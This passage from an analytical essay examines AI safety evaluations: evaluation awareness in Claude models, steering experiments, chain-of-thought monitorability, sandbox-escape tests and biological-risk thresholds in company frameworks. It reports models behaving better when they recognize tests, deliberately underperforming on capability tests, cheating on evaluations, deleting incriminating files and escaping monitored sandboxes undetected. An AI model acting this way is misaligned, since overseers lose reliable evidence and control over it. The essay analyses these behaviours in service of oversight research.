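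The rule should also state what kind of evidence can resolve a doubt. Higher user ratings can resolve a doubt about whether people will find a model annoying, but not about whether it flatters them.

Executives could still overrule the testers, but a named person would have to record the reason and what evidence would prove the decision wrong. After a few dozen releases, the company could compare those records with what happened to learn how often its testers' doubts had predicted trouble. It could then raise or lower the number of objections needed to delay a launch.

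## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models: tests that the model can recognize

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it had hundreds of test scenarios for bad behavior, including sycophancy, and the model did far better on them than its predecessors. But the model also wrote, often correctly, that it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

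Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness." Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* notes that car crash tests don't have this complication. The defense programs' indicators didn't have it either, because the aircraft and ships couldn't distort the figures the way contractors and officials could.

### How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test

Anthropic's broadest test of behavior was an automated audit. Staff wrote about 400 short instructions, each describing a situation that might tempt or trick a model into doing harm. An AI model based on Claude Opus 4.1 acted out each situation with Sonnet 4.5, often over dozens of messages, and another copy of Opus 4.1 graded the transcript. Sonnet 4.5 scored less than half as high as the previous best model, Claude Sonnet 4, on "misaligned behavior," a catch-all for helping with misuse and for harmful acts on the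 model's own initiative.

In about 13 percent of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. In one early audit, the simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then abandoning it as soon as the model raised a complication. The model wrote, "I think you're testing me," after the third reversal.

Two outside evaluators found higher rates in their own scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found that Sonnet 4.5 made unprompted remarks about being in a test 16.6 percent of the time, against 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being tested 58 percent of the time, against 22 percent for Opus 4.1. The rates depend heavily on how contrived the scenarios are, so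 none of them applies to the model in general. Anthropic found no such remarks in a small sample from its dangerous-capability evaluations.

AISI also asked the model directly whether a given situation was a test or real use, and Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. It may therefore have been no better at recognizing tests, just more likely to mention them. If so, the scores of earlier models could have had the same problem without anyone noticing. Anthropic also suspects that some earlier models saw that a scenario was fictional and "played along," which would have made them look worse in the tests than they were.

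This could happen without anyone at Anthropic cheating. The company had widened its safety training to cover behavior similar to what some of the tests measured, and it suspects that the model's remarks are related to that training. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, since practice on artificial temptations may teach a model to recognize them as well as to resist temptation. Anthropic had an interest in good scores, and it deserves credit for publishing the evidence against them in the same document.

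### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any recognition it doesn't put into words, so Anthropic's researchers also examined Sonnet 4.5's activations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text. Researchers can find directions in these numbers that correspond roughly to concepts. Between an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and the final one, directions related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activity increased most during tests of misbehavior.

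The researchers picked 14 directions that seemed related to recognizing a test. To derive some of them, they took pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario," and subtracted the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. Then they reran the tests while pushing the activations the opposite way, so that the model would treat its situation as more real.

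The main test set had 100 "honeypots," invented situations in which an AI agent could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Two other sets, used to repeat the experiment, tempted the model to sabotage research or commit financial crimes.

| Test set | Normal model mentions a test | Misbehavior, normal model | Misbehavior, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
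| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers pushed the honeypot activations along ten random directions with the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so an arbitrary disturbance probably did not cause the damage in the main experiment.

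In one honeypot, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests that the normal model refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the altered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its thinking.

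Anthropic concluded that recognition explains part of the improvement since Sonnet 4 but not all of it, which seems fair. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. Suppressing recognition in Sonnet 4.5 erased most of its advantage in the worst result, but less than half with most directions. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its improvement under suppression. These figures are rough. The suppression did not always remove the model's remarks about tests, so it may have understated the effect of recognition, while picking the worst of 14 results from only 100 prompts may have overstated it.

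The altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios instead of pursuing its own goals. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and thinks that recognizing a test may just make its ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for deciding how to fix the model, but less for someone reading the score, which overstates how well the model behaves under either explanation.

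### How recognition lowers the measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tempting situations when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it does see one. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of the rest, so testers will measure a rate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percent, one fifth of its rate with real users.

If a model misbehaves on 0.4 percent of prompts, a test of only 100 independent prompts has a 67 percent chance of finding no misbehavior. If the rate is 2 percent, the chance is 13 percent.

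Comparisons between models can mislead too. If the previous model also misbehaved 2 percent of the time but recognized only 40 percent of tests, its measured rate was 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percent. Misbehavior then appears to have fallen by two thirds in the new model, although real users would see no difference.

The arithmetic so far assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes does, it will behave better with real users too, and the error shrinks.

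| Share of tests recognized | Share of real use mistaken for a test | Measured rate | Rate in real use | Real rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 |

In the last row, the model is as likely to take a real request for a test as it is to recognize an actual test, so the test is accurate. A score is distorted when the model can tell the two apart, and a high rate of evaluation awareness alone does not distort it. Anthropic expected that Sonnet 4.5 would only rarely mistake a real request for a test and refuse it, which would put the model closer to the first row.

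The example also assumes that the model never misbehaves in tests it recognizes. If it misbehaved in 1 percent of them, the measured rate would be 1.2 percent and the error much smaller. Another assumption is that how tempting a situation is doesn't affect whether the model recognizes it as a test. But the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognize, and they may also be the most likely to make an unsuspecting model misbehave. The tests the model fails to recognize would then be the mild ones, and the true rate in extreme situations could be more than five times the measured one.

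Testers might try to correct the score by discarding every test that the model mentions recognizing. This works if the model mentions every test it recognizes, since the remaining 20 percent of tests show the full 2 percent rate. But if it mentions only half of them, 60 percent of the tests remain, and the model failed to recognize only a third of those. The corrected rate is then 0.67 percent, a third of the true rate.

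### The case that awareness changes little

Anthropic believed its evidence for Sonnet 4.5's safety was sound even though the model could recognize some tests, and some of its reasons are good. Staff had used early versions for ordinary programming for some time, and an AI monitor had checked about a tenth of the model's actions in the company's coding tool. The monitor found no more concerning behavior than with earlier models. Most of the scenarios that prompted remarks about testing would also have seemed suspicious to a human reader, and many subtler scenarios never prompted such remarks.

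The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model's scores also improved in tests with too little context for it to know whether the situation was real. Recognition can't explain that part of the improvement. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 similarly reports that awareness of tests has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far, even though the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did and its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

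Apollo's results fit this view less well. Sonnet 4.5 did not engage in strategic deception in any of Apollo's tests, while comparison models did so in up to 12 percent of cases on some tasks. But in at least some scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when it wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the low deception rate.

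Whether an increase is "modest" also depends on the starting point. Raising a rate from 0.4 to 2 percent adds less than two percentage points, but it means five times as many incidents. Ordinary programming gives a model few chances to commit blackmail or hide evidence, so months of uneventful use are weak evidence of how it would respond to such a chance. Awareness of being tested probably explains a minority of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. It is a bigger problem for rare, extreme situations, where testers rely mostly on contrived scenarios.

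The tests for those situations have missed problems. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 records that in September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." Anthropic cited incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not the model's behavioral scores.

### A higher count without an estimate of its effect

Anthropic has changed how it counts cases of test recognition since 2025. For Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, an AI investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts.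 The figure was 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

The 43 percent figure is not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13 percent, which counted written objections. A chart of both would show awareness more than tripling in about a year, though much of the difference could come from the new method. The Navy's frigate figures had a similar break when the Navy changed how it credited documents. The rise from 32 to 43 percent is better evidence of growing awareness, because both figures appear to come from the same method.

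cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction. The complaint is justified. Suppose the model never misbehaved in the 43 percent of cases and behaved normally in the rest. The measured rate would be 57 percent of the true one. But if the choices that awareness influenced were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the odd setup, the measured rate could be exactly right. Without an estimate of the effect, readers can't tell which figure to use.

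With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025, Anthropic instead withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often recognized them as tests. Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations." Withholding a misleading score of zero is better than publishing it alone, but it would have been better still to publish it with the share of tests the model recognized, so that outsiders could judge how little they could rely on it.

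Government testers face the same uncertainty. Two Claude models from 2026 were more willing than earlier ones to help with safety research, but AISI warned that it could not rule out that knowing they were being evaluated had affected the models' behavior.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort capability tests too. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose when it saw clues that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability. A low score on a dangerous task could keep a model below a capability threshold that it should have crossed. Scores can also be too high, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

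### Visible reasoning as a weakening indicator

Much of the evidence about Sonnet 4.5 came from its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Testers read it for signs that the model has spotted a test, plans to deceive someone or is cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

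OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only what the model does and says. In one of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, researchers told the model to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without arousing the suspicion of an AI monitor. The model succeeded 43 percent of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning, and 1.5 percent of the time when the monitor could.

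Reasoning text is a good indicator only while a model has to write down the important steps and has little control over what it writes. As recently as March 2026, the condition about control looked fairly secure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning, and the company called this reassuring.

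By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better text prediction in initial training and some changes to a model's architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Because these training methods and architecture changes are ordinary ways to improve a model, a company can weaken this safety indicator unintentionally and may have to give up some performance to preserve it.

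AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

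These tests show what models can do on instruction. AISI has no figures on how often models leave something important out of their reasoning in ordinary use, and such omissions may be rare. The trend is still worrying. In May, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected oversight to erode. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

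Watching a model's actions only partly makes up for the loss. AISI told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The Mythos 5.2 figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, escaped without an alert in 32 percent of attempts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

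Models' own accounts are not much help either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models in AISI's study of cheating described their behavior as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and rarely flagged the cheating in their reasoning.

This makes a falling count of bad behavior harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 percent of those cases, so the dashboard shows 0.9 percent. If the next model misbehaves just as often but reveals less in its reasoning, and the monitor catches only 45 percent of cases, the dashboard shows 0.45 percent and the company appears to have halved the misbehavior. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time,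 and both changes would lower the count.

OpenAI is particularly exposed to this problem because it treats monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to justify its decisions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on GPT-6 Astra, objects that OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring for key evidence that the model behaves well. The objection doesn't show that Astra behaves badly, but it does mean that OpenAI needs to measure how much misbehavior its monitor misses, for example by planting known cases and counting how many the monitor finds.

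Counts of evaluation awareness have the same weakness when they rely on what a model writes. If a future model mentioned tests in only 5 percent of transcripts, it might be noticing them less often or just writing about them less often.

### More realistic tests, real use and a look inside

The natural first step is to make the tests more realistic. For the Sonnet 4.5 audits, Anthropic used another copy of Opus 4.1 to filter out messages with needlessly implausible details before they reached the model. The filter cut evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and raised measured misbehavior by about 5 percent, which suggests that the unfiltered audit had been too lenient. But a filter can only remove unnecessary clues. A scenario in which an AI discovers both a plan to replace it and a chance to blackmail the person responsible will look suspicious however well written it is. Models are also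 likely to get better at noticing smaller clues.

Testers can also use real conversations and work. A company might have the new model answer past conversations, with users' permission and personal details removed. Or it might monitor the new model while its own staff work with it, as Anthropic did. The model then gets the kind of material it will get after release, but ordinary use contains few extreme situations. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a review of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Testers could edit real cases to add a temptation, but each edit gives the model another clue that it is being tested. Past conversations are also fixed, so replaying them works poorly for long tasks in which each step depends on the last.

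Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to suppress the model's recognition of a test and see whether its behavior changes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the error in a score, but it is still crude. Anthropic's researchers set the strength of the intervention by trial and error, and they could not fully rule out that some of the directions they suppressed represented both recognition of a test and ethical behavior. Suppressing such a direction would make the model behave worse even if it had never suspected a test.

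Such checks require access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator who can only send messages to a model has no good way to tell an honest model from one that has recognized the evaluator.

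Anthropic also tries to make recognition harmless. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, the scores would be accurate even if models recognized every test. But Anthropic would have to confirm it by comparing how models behave when they recognize a test and when they don't, and as models improve, fewer tests will go unrecognized.

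## Biological risk thresholds in company safety frameworks

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly concerned how the model behaves. Tests of what a model can do determine which safeguards it gets. That decision is hard for biological weapons because the experiment that would settle it, giving people a model and seeing whether they can build a weapon, would be unethical. Companies have to infer the danger from safer tests, and the inference can fail at several points.

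### From a test score to a claim about risk

Testers usually start with knowledge questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. They then set practical tasks on a computer, such as planning an experiment. In a rarer and more expensive test, they give the model to beginners and measure whether they get further with it than without it. Finally, the company must judge how much that help would raise the chance of harm, which no test measures.

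A model that passes an exam may still give poor advice during a project that lasts weeks. Beginners may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Someone who has learned the skills still needs materials, a place to work and the intent to kill people.

A low score can also mislead. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model may also underperform on purpose, as Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

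Novices do much better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The one exception was a long-form virology test, where novices with and without AI scored about the same.

The last step, judging how much harm a model's help could lead to, is mostly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses the estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026 for novel biological weapons, which could do far more damage than Covid-19 did. Anthropic put the chance that a given group or state tries to make one at 1 to 10 percent, and gave the same range for the chance that an attempt succeeds. It put the chance that the weapon is then released, deliberately or accidentally, at 5 to 20 percent per decade.

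Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group or state, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. For ten groups or states, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz suspects that even the top is too low. A better capability test would not narrow this range much, because it doesn't measure how many people want such a weapon.

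### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

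The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. It commented on the design but did not control it.

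The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. At the usual 0.05 threshold, AI had no significant effect on the main outcome or on any single task among all participants. The cell culture result for regular attenders is significant, but it is one of many comparisons, so it deserves some caution.

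So few people finished that the main result is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

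AI appeared to help a little on the other measures. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

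Access to the models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners a modest advantage, but it did not turn most of them into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

### What the trial implies for the models of late 2026

The trial provides very little evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help, because models are now much stronger and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

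The trial is more useful for predicting which obstacles might disappear first. Participants struggled with a task that required analyzing genetic sequences because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models can fix such errors, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that already make fewer. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. A stronger chatbot may help less with technique, at least until it can observe and correct the user's hand movements.

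The participants were a reasonable match for the people covered by Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. That threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and 82 percent of the participants came from science and technology fields. But they could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend a year. On the other hand, the trial made the tasks easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and not requiring participants to obtain materials.

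The trial is too slow to repeat for every new model. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months later. Between September 1 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would release far fewer models, but without it the company has to rely on quicker tests, and it is uncertain how well those predict what real beginners can do.

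### When a company cannot rule out the risk

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and tighter security around the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed its biological threshold. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it added the protections without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

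Opus 4 was also one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, and whether the trial's results would require safeguards for it depends on the standard of proof. If a company must add safeguards only once a test shows that the model significantly helps beginners, it could leave them out, because the trial did not show this. But the trial also could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. If a doubling counts as significant help, a company that must add safeguards unless a test rules out such help would have to add them.

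For a harm this large, requiring the company to rule out the risk seems the better standard. It also gives the company a reason to test well, because a small, careless study rarely proves anything and so won't help the company show that its model is safe. If safeguards are required only after proof of danger, an inconclusive study lets the company avoid adding them.

The standard can hinder legitimate research, though, because biologists who want to cure diseases ask many of the same questions as people who want to cause them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because so many had been false alarms. The company kept blocking dual-use work such as virology. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the count is informative only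 alongside a test of how many dangerous requests get through.

By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1. It places the model below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

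Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed a biological risk threshold, according to the model's system card. The burden of proof seems to have shifted. In 2025 doubt was enough to trigger stronger protections, but in 2026 Anthropic could decide that a model had not crossed the threshold despite its doubts.

In practice the difference may be small. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 (the general release of Mythos 5.1) and later Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. For a model that crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly promises to extend the existing protections to more kinds of use. The policy recommends much stronger security against theft for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt it alone. A threshold with mild consequences at least gives the company less reason to deny that a model has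 crossed it.

The safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. According to Mowshowitz, the traffic involved about 50,000 people and was labeled as internal use, which exempted it from the biology classifiers. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and judged the overall biological risk low. But a reader who saw "ASL-3 protections: active" on a dashboard during those months would not have known about the exemption.

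CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This is evidence that trained people may look for such help, but it doesn't show that the models would have given them much.

### Whether the tests would catch a step change

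In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. The tests gave teams of experts difficult research problems to solve with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 and 14 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
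- No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Doing 15 days' work in 16 hours is 7.5 times as fast, assuming eight-hour working days. This figure comes from graders' estimates rather than a comparison with teams that worked without the model, so it is much weaker evidence than Hong and colleagues'. Speed is also less alarming when the resulting plans are not feasible. Anthropic found that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging novelty.

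Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have counted as crossing it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The doubt is reasonable because Anthropic's verdict depends more on a few of the model's weaknesses than on its strengths, which keep improving. If better software or a more skilled user made up for the model's poor judgment, the verdict could change without a new model. The teams in the test also reported problems with the tools around the model, which may have lowered their scores.

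Comparing each model with the last one can also hide cumulative gains. If every release is 15 percent more capable than the one before, each looks like a modest improvement, but after five releases capability has doubled (1.15⁵ = 2.01). Anthropic also considers absolute weaknesses, but its verdict would be easier to trust if it stated before testing that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would trigger the higher threshold. It could set that score below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for the better tools and more skilled users that will come after release.

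### How the frameworks have changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

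In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of its own plans and one of recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong protections and it does not. Neither promise applies if a less careful competitor is close behind.

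Anthropic defends the change with the serious argument that the danger to society depends on all developers, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

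Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that it would hurt because competitors could pull ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic gave up its obligation to pause, though it clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit, which was never in doubt.

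OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Those conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

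In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the trust that helps oversee the company can request an outside review. Mowshowitz was skeptical of these reports at first but changed his mind after the August one disclosed several embarrassing failures. The trust had not requested a review of that report. Outsiders now learn more about the risks than under the old policy, but have less assurance about how Anthropic will respond.

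### Learning, or a new baseline

A framework that never changed would soon be useless, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test the models of 2026. But replacing a threshold can also hide the fact that a company missed the old one, just as the F-35 program's new baselines hid earlier overruns.

Hong and colleagues made a legitimate change to their threshold. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied made the original amount unrealistic. Such a late change would ordinarily be alarming, but they made it before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have known which group would benefit.

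When AI companies revise their frameworks, they almost always know roughly how their next models perform and how the old rule would burden them.

| Change to Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's reason | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: test every six months, not every three | Rushed tests are worse tests | It had just missed the old deadline by three days |
| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Described only as a minor revision | It activated the standard eight days later |
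| February 2026: no unilateral promise to pause | Competitors may not pause | It said the promise had not yet been tested |
| May 2026: new definition of the novel-weapons threshold | Tracks the real danger better | Models were getting better at helping experts |

Anthropic's change to the testing deadline seems mostly to reflect what it learned from experience. The three-day delay did no harm, Anthropic admitted it, and the reason is believable, although doubling the interval was a generous response to such a short delay. The change to the security standard is harder to defend. Protecting against insiders is difficult, and the old standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

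The novel-weapons threshold matters most for the verdict on Mythos 5.2. In February, the policy covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. The new definition, as Mowshowitz describes it, covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that makes experts several times faster but cannot replace them might cross the February threshold and stay below the current one. Anthropic may well be right that replacing experts is the bigger danger, but it could remove much of the suspicion about the change by publishing its judgment of each new model under both definitions for about a year.

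To its credit, Anthropic keeps the old versions public and marks the changes in most of the later ones. Some revisions have added to the rules rather than loosening them. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in March 2025 one for models that could help state weapons programs.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should obey a threshold even when they believe crossing it would be harmless in a particular case, because "that is what commitments are for," but also accepts that companies would never adopt a strict rule if they could never relax it. That seems right, and it suggests making changes slow instead of impossible. For example, a company could apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train, so the old threshold would still apply to the model that prompted the change.

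### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers should not set these thresholds at all. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts decided together how much danger from nuclear power the public should accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. AI companies now estimate the risks of their own systems and also decide whether those risks are acceptable, and they use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism."

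Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026, a year later, fits that description fairly well. A company that relaxes its promises because competitors might not keep similar ones lets the competition determine how much risk the public bears.

Their claim that developers are *lowering* accepted standards is strongest for military systems, their main subject, where engineering standards already exist. For help with biological weapons, there was no accepted standard to lower. The older standards also might not be stricter. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths per million people per year. The top of Anthropic's range for novel weapons is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2 percent per year. If such an attack killed one person in a hundred, the average risk would be 0.002 × 0.01, or 20 deaths per million people per year, a fifth of Starr's limit.

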